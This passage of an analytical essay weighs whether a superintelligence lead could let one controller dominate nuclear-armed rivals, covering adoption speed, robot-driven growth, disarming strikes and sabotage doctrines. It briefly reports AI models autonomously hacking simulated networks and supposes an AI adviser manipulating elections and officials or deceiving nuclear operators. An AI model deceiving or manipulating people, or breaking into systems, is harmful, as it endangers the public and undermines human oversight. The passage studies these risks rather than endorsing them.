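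*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops in AI software, chip design and chip production. The two chip loops have to wait for manufacturing, and a large increase in the number of chips eventually requires new factories. The software loop avoids this wait, but it makes the leader's AI more capable without giving the leader more hardware.

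Memory chips became scarce in 2026 as AI data centres bought more of them. While output can't grow much, the richest buyer can still get more by outbidding other industries or its rivals, and a government can requisition what it needs. A leader in AI could therefore expand its computing power faster than the world's chip production grows, but only until it had taken most of the supply.

Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) presents a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, which describes the United States and China as each strong where the other is weak. The United States has the most advanced chips and models but is short of minerals and has an ageing electricity grid. China has plenty of power and strong manufacturing but lacks the best chips.

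They also treat money as a constraint, since the American government spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than it spent on defence. A leader that expected its AI to pay for itself within a few years could borrow against the expected returns, but only from lenders who also expected them.

### Why adoption might take decades

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects depend on how people put it to use, not that it is unimportant. They expect the full economic effects to take decades, even if the technology advances quickly.

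*AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, rejects the idea that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is partly because the technology spreads between countries and partly because inventing it is easier than putting it to use. The paper notes that even in the Industrial Revolution annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, and that the period was remarkable because the growth went on for decades. It argues that the weakest sector will hold back the rest of the economy, and that cheap AI doesn't remove the other obstacles. It gives the example of the Roman Empire, which had steam power but no industrial revolution.

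In his lecture, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations, laws and whole industries adapt. He thinks the last stage is the slowest and has hardly begun.

His main historical example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Factory owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and were disappointed. The large gains came only after they realised they could take electric power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the building around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers. These changes took about 40 years.

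He sees something similar in software engineering, where companies have adopted AI unusually fast. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. Engineers still have to find out what customers want, decide what to build, test it, fit it into other systems and take responsibility for the result. By the formula above, doing that third instantly makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

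Narayanan's team also tested models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A system that always succeeds at the same 70 percent of its tasks is useful because an employer can give it just those tasks. One that fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time gets the same score on an ordinary benchmark but is much harder to use. Unreliability explains some of the caution about today's AI, but it is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because a system that made frequent careless mistakes wouldn't exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

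People can also be slow to use tools they already have. According to slides Narayanan presented in 2025, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The newsletter cites air traffic control as an institution that seems unable to modernise, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

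Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he supposes that AGI exists, or soon will, and asks how it would change the balance between the United States and China. A country with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. He thinks attempts to turn AGI into power could sometimes fail altogether.

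Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the balance:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more control over what people around the world see and hear
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

Stokes expects each to work in complicated ways and to have limits. Loss of control would weaken the country that suffered it, though that possibility falls outside the claim about an aligned superintelligence. The political effects could also weaken the leading country, and Stokes recommends that the United States cushion AGI's effects on society to keep Americans from turning against one another.

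These mechanisms also need different amounts of physical work. A country could change what billions of people read by updating software they already use, but faster growth requires new factories, and many new weapons require production lines. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy as a whole, a leader might gain influence over public opinion much sooner than it gained wealth.

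### Using the AI in-house

Most of the evidence for slow adoption comes from cases where millions of separate firms and people each decide whether a new technology is worth the trouble. The domination claim is about a single controller with its own workforce. That controller can put its AI to work on its own projects without first persuading hospitals or law firms to use it.

AI companies already adopt their own products far faster than everyone else. According to Binder, researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Narayanan's figures, saving time on coding would by itself make progress at most 1.5 times as fast, which suggests that AI was also speeding up other parts of Anthropic's work.

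A controller could also avoid much of the reorganisation that took factory owners 40 years. Those owners had buildings, workers and habits left over from steam. A company that builds a new factory around AI has no old layout to rearrange, and it could immediately copy whatever worked to its next factory. Binder thinks the arrival of AI workers is more like the arrival of skilled labourers, who can start using the machines and software they find, than like the spread of trains or cars. But Narayanan thinks AI won't be a drop-in replacement for workers, just as electric power wasn't one for steam. Binder seems more likely to be right about a superintelligence than about current models, because intelligence helps with fitting into an unfamiliar organisation.

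Governments can make organisations change much faster than they otherwise would. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American government halted the production of civilian cars in about two months, and the car makers switched to making tanks, trucks and aircraft parts. A state that believed its survival depended on AI could do something similar. A company couldn't order other firms' factories to convert, but it could buy them or offer their owners better terms.

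Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, which belongs to the system, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They expect businesses to keep AI under human supervision because carelessness is expensive, and they want regulation to give businesses further reasons to. But the controller of an aligned superintelligence would decide how much power to give it, and stands to gain the most from giving it a great deal. Their argument then depends on whether anyone else could stop the controller.

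"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that its whole argument might be wrong, and says this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Even then, it expects outside obstacles to remain. The framework is therefore most useful if no intelligence explosion has happened, which is also when the early steps of the domination claim are weakest.

### Robots that build robots

A superintelligence with no robots could begin by directing people. Davidson and MacAskill discuss an industrial expansion in three phases, in which AI first directs human labour, then machines reproduce themselves without human help, and finally manufacturers learn to build things with atomic precision. The first phase could start immediately, since people can take instructions through a phone or headset and use the tools they already have. Amodei also expects AI to order materials and direct experiments by telling people what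 to do.

The gains from this phase depend on how badly people now use their machines. An expert adviser for every worker would reduce mistakes and idle time and let untrained people do skilled jobs. But a machine tool that already runs all day can't produce much more, even with expert advice.

The second phase needs robots, and Binder argues that they would be cheap. A humanoid robot has roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, so it should cost tens of thousands of dollars if produced in similar numbers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

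To work out how fast such robots could expand the economy, Binder used the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs. He calculated that the economy could double roughly once a year if it reinvested everything it made and built its own workers. Even with construction delays included, it would double in well under two years. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be 20 months.

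An automated economy can grow this fast because it can staff its new factories. Today, more factories would be of little use without more workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Binder's calculation assumes no new science and no superintelligence, so better technology could shorten the doubling time.

The expansion would start slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, total economic output takes several years to double because suitable robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Thirty million robots running around the clock would work as many hours as 126 million people working 40-hour weeks.

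Binder doesn't think scarce materials would stop the expansion. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive minerals would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years at today's costs. He thinks regulation would slow growth, but that governments would find it hard to prevent because the profits would go to whichever place allowed the robots. According to the introduction to his interview on Forethought's podcast, he finds that the economy would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

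Binder's tables show how fast a complete machine economy could copy itself, but they are less informative about how long it would take to complete one. Their weak point is the assumption of full automation. A few tasks that robots couldn't do would matter little if people could take them over, but one missing material or machine could stop a whole production line.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for much faster growth later, with doubling times as short as a week. This estimate is much more speculative than Binder's because nobody has built anything like the machines such growth would need.

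### How the delay affects a lead

Binder observes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A three-month head start means about 1.2 times, which wouldn't allow anyone to dominate the world. If output doubled every week, the same three months would mean about 8,000 times the production. Physical limits therefore protect a close follower early in an industrial expansion, but may not do so later.

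A limit that delays both sides equally does not change the leader's head start. If a leader and a follower three months behind both need 30 months to build a new kind of factory, the leader's factory opens three months earlier. The leader's AI might be vastly better than the follower's for the first three months, but that advantage would not yet have produced a factory. By the time the leader's factory opened, the follower would have had superintelligence for 27 months.

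A leader can therefore use its monopoly on superintelligence only for what it can finish before its lead ends. A five-year lead would be long enough to build many chip factories and data centres, and perhaps the first tens of millions of robots. A lead of a few months would be too short for any of these, unless AI made construction several times faster.

Other limits favour one side. While new factories are under construction, both countries have to rely on what they already have. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so slow chip production would help it keep running more AI. China's strength in manufacturing could help it in the robot phase, because growth multiplies whatever machines a country starts with. Suppose the follower starts a year after the leader but with twice the industrial capacity the leader started with, and each country's capacity doubles every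 year once it starts. The leader will have only just caught up when the follower starts, and the two will stay level after that.

Adoption could favour either country. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in a ChinaTalk interview that power shifts towards countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their economies, and that China is worse at this than at inventing. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, having found China well behind in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training. But these weaknesses slow adoption across many independent firms, so they would matter less if the Chinese government used AI directly in factories it controlled. A democratic government might then lose more time to lawsuits and public opposition than China lost to poor training.

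A follower can also use a delay to copy the leader. It can see which of the leader's new factories work, hire people who helped build them, and avoid the leader's failures. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That would be worth doing only if the United States expected to have time to use the technology. A leader building on a large scale would also find it harder to keep its work secret, since other countries' satellites can photograph construction sites.

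The delays matter least for what the leader can do with existing equipment. Writing software, breaking into computer networks and influencing what people believe all require chips and electricity, but no new factories. A leader only a few months ahead would have to rely on these methods and on the machines and weapons it already controls.

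## Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear-armed rivals

The fourth step of the domination claim is that the leader could turn its AI into enough military strength to defeat every rival. Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to this. North Korea can resist a vastly richer country partly because it could destroy several of that country's cities if attacked. China has hundreds of warheads and Russia has thousands, so a leader that could beat any army but couldn't prevent nuclear retaliation would still have to bargain with both.

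### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy strikes first. A country can have it with smaller forces than its enemy's, as long as enough warheads would survive any attack and reach targets the enemy can't bear to lose. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

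In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over matters that Russia's leaders consider vital. A stronger state can still impose sanctions and fight smaller wars, but it can't dominate the world, because that would threaten the survival of a rival's government, which its leaders would be most willing to risk nuclear war to protect.

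A leader that wanted to dominate a nuclear-armed rival could try to remove the rival's second-strike capability by destroying its weapons, blocking the order to fire them or shooting down the missiles. It could also try to deter retaliation by destroying most of the rival's weapons and keeping many of its own in reserve. The rival's government might then surrender rather than fire the few weapons it had left and lose its cities. Or the leader could gain control so gradually that the rival never had a good occasion to use its weapons.

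### Aschenbrenner's argument and its successors

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known early statement of the case that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and used the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

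Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows only what better technology can do to an army that can't strike its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner addressed nuclear deterrents separately. He expected better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces from inside the rival's territory, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also pointed to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. But at that rate, three out of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through.

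Later versions of this argument are more cautious or more detailed. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, lists the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* alongside Aschenbrenner's essay as works in which even a small initial lead could become decisive. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He isn't sure that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume it couldn't.

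The most concrete recent argument that a lead in AI could undermine nuclear deterrence is Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale argues that nuclear arsenals have been protected mainly by the enormous cost of building everything needed to destroy them. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth for the country that leads in AI. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, or even on improved robots.

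Specialists disagree over whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons in more hands, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which introduces a collection of expert papers commissioned with RAND.

### How complete a disarming strike has to be

Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear warheads, which is as many as a single submarine can carry, according to Winter-Levy. An attack that destroys 95 percent of them leaves ten. If the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each warhead, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

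| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left out of 200 | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | About 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 95% | 10 | About 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Several warheads travel on the same missile or submarine, so their chances of survival are not independent. If four submarines carry 50 warheads each, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine, it has an 81 percent chance of destroying all 200 warheads. The average number left is still ten, but there is now a 19 percent chance that at least 50 survive. A reckless leader might find those odds more tempting, though failure would be much worse.

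With missile defence, the first attack doesn't have to destroy as many warheads. If each of the 200 warheads independently has a 5 percent chance of surviving the attack, and the defence stops 90 percent of those fired afterwards, an average of one gets through, with about a 37 percent chance that none do. Most proposals combine several measures because imperfect measures can be far more effective together than alone.

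How many surviving enemy weapons a leader would accept is a political question. Under the theory of mutually assured destruction, destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is of little use, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long followed damage limitation instead, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader who took that view could threaten war more credibly even without being able to destroy every enemy weapon. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that deterrence can fail if a dictator doesn't care what happens to the country's people, or if shelters could protect them.

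### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months, somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and the submarines make so little noise that they sometimes collide with one another. An attacker would have to locate every submarine on patrol at the same moment and sink them all within minutes.

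Pimpale proposes using satellites to find submarines and underwater drones to follow them. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Laser satellites could also detect a stationary submarine, down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Satellites would sometimes lose track of the submarines, so the drones would have to follow each one once it was found.

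Winter-Levy points out that most underwater drones can't travel far or communicate secretly over long distances. Covering the whole ocean would also require putting sensors in waters that the rival patrols, where it could sabotage them. Defenders can jam sensors and play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. They can also keep their submarines close to home, as Russia and China generally do. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

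That forecast could be badly wrong if AI speeds up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, bringing a century of progress in ten years. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would then enter service when science was already 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of the submarine's working life. At that pace, 20 years of safety would shrink to two. But this is an illustration rather than a prediction, and the sensors would still have to be built and deployed after the science advanced.

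The Cold War offers some evidence about how much submarine tracking would have to improve to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the Navy never came close to being able to sink them all at once.

Mobile launchers look easier for AI to find, because finding them partly means sorting images and signals. The United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine. Better analysis would shrink the area in which each launcher might be hiding, and so reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy it. In open country, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 3 square kilometres one minute after it was last seen, and within about 314 square kilometres after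 ten minutes.

The defender can cheaply increase the uncertainty about where a truck is. If the truck drives twice as fast, the area it could be in quadruples. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting, building decoys, moving at night and, in a crisis, shooting down the attacker's satellites. The trucks also keep moving while a missile is in flight. Pimpale suggests firing missiles from submarines on low trajectories that travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, but a truck could drive ten kilometres in that time. The attacker would need to redirect its warheads on the way or use enough of them to cover the whole area.

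Silos don't move, but a defender that sees missiles coming can fire its own before they arrive. So an attacker would also have to strike too quickly for the defender to react, or blind its warning system.

### Shooting down missiles

A defence against a full Russian or Chinese attack would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Rivals can add more missiles, mix decoys with real warheads, or fire from unexpected directions. They could also attack without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a country could smuggle bombs into its enemy's territory in advance.

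Pimpale's answer is based on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile costs stay the same, the advantage shifts to the defender. The leader in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

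In his example, the price of interceptors falls a hundredfold, although he predicts only a tenfold fall in costs generally. After a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile. Interceptors in low orbit also circle the Earth, so most would be too far away when a particular missile took off, and stopping each missile would require many interceptors in orbit.

The tenfold fall is uncertain. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research, development and administration make up between 49 and 69 percent of their spending. If AI made all of that free, their products would become only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale gives two reasons to expect some of this fall. Production includes office work, and parts such as navigation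 sensors are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. Military products may involve even more paperwork that could be automated. A superintelligence with advanced robots could cut costs further, but the leader would first have to build the factories.

### Disrupting command systems

A rival with plenty of surviving weapons couldn't retaliate if it couldn't order anyone to fire them. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications stations. An attacker would have to disable enough of them at once to prevent any valid order from getting through. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for a nuclear bomb to destroy even if an attacker found them. Britain's missile submarines also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain no longer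 exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a response if an attack had killed its leaders.

Hacking seems to be the part of this route that AI could improve most. Even delaying a launch could give other weapons time to destroy the launchers, so hacking wouldn't have to disable everything permanently. Amodei argues that if one country had by far the best AI, others might be unable to defend their computers, even if defence was normally easier than attack. He also worries about attacks on the satellites that detect launches, and about AI persuading or deceiving the people who operate nuclear weapons.

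A recent British test supports part of this worry. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. They did so without human help in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in, and the security was stronger than on the network that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat in April. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

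Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the attacker because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model extra access at the start.

The result is weak evidence about military command systems. These combine old and new equipment, and some parts may have no connection to an outside network, although an attacker might still reach them through suppliers or staff. Operators would be watching for intruders, and detecting one could start a war in which the attacker had lost the advantage of surprise. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network. Winter-Levy notes that it would have to practise on a model, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge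 of a rival's most secret systems.

Even 12 successes out of 12 don't establish the near-certainty that a disarming strike needs. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true success rate on the simulated network could be as low as 78 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. However, these models are well short of superintelligence, so their speed of improvement is more informative than their remaining failures.

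### Drones and unknown weapons

Large numbers of drones could attack nuclear forces directly. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web used cheap drones to attack Russian strategic bombers. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst who said a $500 drone could destroy a bomber worth tens of millions. Russia had long warned that even a conventional attack on its nuclear forces could bring a nuclear response, but Ukraine attacked anyway and Russia didn't use nuclear weapons.

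The bombers were parked in the open on known airfields. A drone small enough to enter a missile base unnoticed would carry too little energy to chase a submarine across an ocean, so the attacker would have to reach the submarines in port or find another way to deal with those at sea. Defenders could shelter aircraft, guard bases with their own drones, and keep more submarines on patrol.

A swarm could also conquer a country without first destroying its nuclear weapons. Amodei suggests that an attacker might invade despite its victim's nuclear threats, because leaders may hesitate to start a nuclear war over an invasion by drones. Ukraine's raid is some evidence that nuclear powers tolerate more than they say they will. But the raid didn't threaten to overthrow the Russian government, and a government facing overthrow would have much less reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum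 doubt that the drones would be available soon enough. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

Aschenbrenner also mentions weapons that nobody has imagined yet, perhaps including a way to deactivate nuclear bombs from a distance. Nobody can say how a defender would respond to an unknown weapon. Pimpale argues in an earlier essay that a new superintelligence would probably reach technologies people already foresee before completely unexpected ones, because the foreseeable ones are easier. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. Pimpale's argument is a reason to concentrate on known routes for the first months or years. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence that has kept improving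 for a decade while rivals stood still.

### What a leader could do in a few months

The quickest ways to defeat a nuclear-armed rival are better analysis of existing intelligence, hacking, and new plans for using existing missiles. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at interpreting data it already collected. But they would notice a fleet of new satellites, sensors across the ocean, or thousands of interceptors in orbit, and would have time to disperse their weapons or build more. They might also attack the project before it was finished.

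This creates a problem for a leader with only a short head start. The methods it could use quickly might destroy most of a rival's arsenal but would probably leave some warheads, and it wouldn't yet have the interceptors to stop them. If it waited to build interceptors, it would lose surprise and much of its lead. A lead of several years would largely solve the problem, provided the rival couldn't get comparable AI or add weapons cheaply enough in the meantime. A lead of a few months seems insufficient against Russia or China, unless the leader would accept losing several cities or the superintelligence found a weapon that avoided this tradeoff.

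Armed forces would also need time to absorb the new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed by Pruet and colleagues, compared the difficulty to sitting at a feast with your jaw wired shut. A controller that relied on automated weapons could avoid some retraining, but its existing submarines and missiles would still have human crews and procedures.

Someone would then have to order an untested attack. Lalwani asks whether a president told that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, and whether that belief would be enough to order a strike. An aligned system would report its uncertainty honestly if asked, but it couldn't report a decoy it had failed to recognise. Lalwani cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who thinks AI could improve military deception as well as detection. But a president who had seen the system answer thousands of difficult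 questions correctly might trust it more than any human adviser.

Moral objections might weaken as weapons became more accurate. Earlier plans for destroying silos used large warheads whose fallout would have killed tens of millions of people. Pimpale thinks precise, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths to tens of thousands, which is within the range of wars that governments already start. That estimate assumes the attack works. If several submarines survived, retaliation could kill far more people.

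### Gaining control without a strike

A leader might avoid nuclear retaliation by never making an obvious attack. Amodei raises the possibility that someone could use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. An AI adviser might spend years cultivating officials, manipulating elections and deepening quarrels in the rival's government. The rival's leaders might owe their positions to the foreign power before they understood what had happened.

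Winter-Levy replies that states have a poor record of using sanctions, information campaigns and hacking to make nuclear powers give up anything vital. That record comes from human efforts, so it is weak evidence about a system far more persuasive than any person. But even a foreign power that helped a friendly politician win an election might find that the politician disobeyed it once in office, and the rival's armed forces would still have their nuclear weapons. To dominate the country, the superintelligence's controller would need lasting power over the people able to launch those weapons.

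Superior technology also does not guarantee control after a victory. Winter-Levy cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States could destroy almost any target but could not get enough people to accept the government it wanted. An obedient robot police force might have changed that, so these wars are better evidence about today's armies than about a controller who no longer needed human soldiers or local support.

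### Cortés and Pizarro

People who think a small group could dominate the world often mention the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century. Joshua Fox, commenting on Grace's summary of Bostrom, wrote that large empires had twice fallen to a few hundred men. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men.

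Other commenters objected that the Spanish had a lot of help. Cortés took the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The Aztecs had driven his army out of the city a year earlier, and smallpox then killed many of the city's defenders. Several hundred Spaniards whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés also joined him. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between two Inca brothers, and epidemics had probably already weakened their empire. Even so, Inca resistance continued for decades.

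Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that it could advise one side in a human war and end up in charge afterward. His point is fair, and it applies equally to the controller of an obedient AI. The Tlaxcalans allied with the Spanish hoping to defeat their enemies, and became subjects of the Spanish king. A superintelligence that was better than anyone else at finding and using divisions between rivals might not need a huge army of its own.

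But neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could retaliate against Spain. If they had been able to destroy Seville after losing their capitals, the Spanish crown would have had a reason to stop Cortés and Pizarro. The conquests therefore show that a small force with better weapons, allies and luck can overthrow a much larger state, but not how to overcome nuclear deterrence.

### The American nuclear monopoly

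From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it didn't dominate the world. The monopoly may have made Soviet leaders more careful, but they still tightened their control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

Part of the reason is that the monopoly was weak. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was kept ready for use, and assembling one took a team of 39 people about two days. In the discussion of Grace's summary, another commenter said that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

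American planners had similar doubts. In May 1949, a committee of officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that even a successful attack would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee didn't expect the attack to force a surrender or to keep the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States probably couldn't have conquered the Soviet Union without greater losses than its leaders would have accepted, whatever their moral views.

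The early 1950s are a better example of restraint. By the end of 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and little ability to deliver them to American cities. An American attack might have destroyed the Soviet state, although Soviet forces could still have done terrible damage in Europe. Eisenhower was troubled by the likely death toll and did not attack, but a controller less troubled by it might have attacked.

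## Whether rivals would act before the lead became decisive

The fifth step of the domination claim is that the leader's rivals fail to stop it in time. A country that expects the leader's superintelligence to leave it helpless has most reason to act while it still can. But the earlier it acts, the weaker its evidence that the danger is real. If it waits for better evidence, the leader may be able to defeat an attack by then.

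A rival could act to stop a lead even if it overestimated the danger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is unclear whether AI could ever give the United States a decisive advantage, but they argue that foreign governments might still go to war to prevent one if they believed it would threaten their survival.

### A rival's options

A rival's mildest option is diplomacy, such as proposing inspections or limits on both countries' projects. If the leading country expected to win, it would have little reason to agree unless refusing would leave it worse off than agreeing.

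Export restrictions would put more pressure on the leader, although in Sytsma's simulations for RAND they rarely stopped a leader in an intelligence explosion. China could blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could hold up chip supplies for months or years. Even then, the leader could keep using the chips it had already installed.

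Espionage might make an attack unnecessary. A rival that stole the leader's models and methods could stay close enough to the leader to have little to fear, and its spies would also learn how near the leader was to superintelligence.

Rivals could also go beyond espionage to sabotage and military attack, which Delaney ranks by severity in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A rival might begin with cyberattacks on data centres, then hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage power connections. More extreme steps would be to assassinate leading researchers or strike data centres with conventional missiles or tactical nuclear weapons. The most severe would be to set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the United States and could set AI back by years. A rival could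 also plant malicious code in the leader's models, or just claim that it had, so that the leader wouldn't dare to rely on them in a war.

At any stage, the rival could look for allies, since a coalition could withhold more supplies and gather more intelligence than one country. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the leader's friends to be alarmed, because they would suffer too if the leader lost control of its AI. If the AI were obedient, though, some of them might prefer to side with the leader and hope for good treatment. Each member of a coalition would also rather have another member carry out the attack and face the retaliation.

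### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that threats of sabotage could keep any country from dominating the rest. They called their theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence. The attacks would begin with covert interference, become more destructive if the project continued, and might eventually extend to targets unrelated to AI.

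To carry out the threat, each country has to know what the other's AI projects are doing. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs design the next generation without human help. Governments would look for one at first by spying and later through agreed inspections.

The threat might restrain a race because a government that expected others to wreck its project would have less reason to start. Trying to protect the project would take money and time away from research. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the threat would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. They argue that countries would be tempted to sabotage one another's projects with or without a doctrine, and that it is safer to agree on warnings and limits beforehand.

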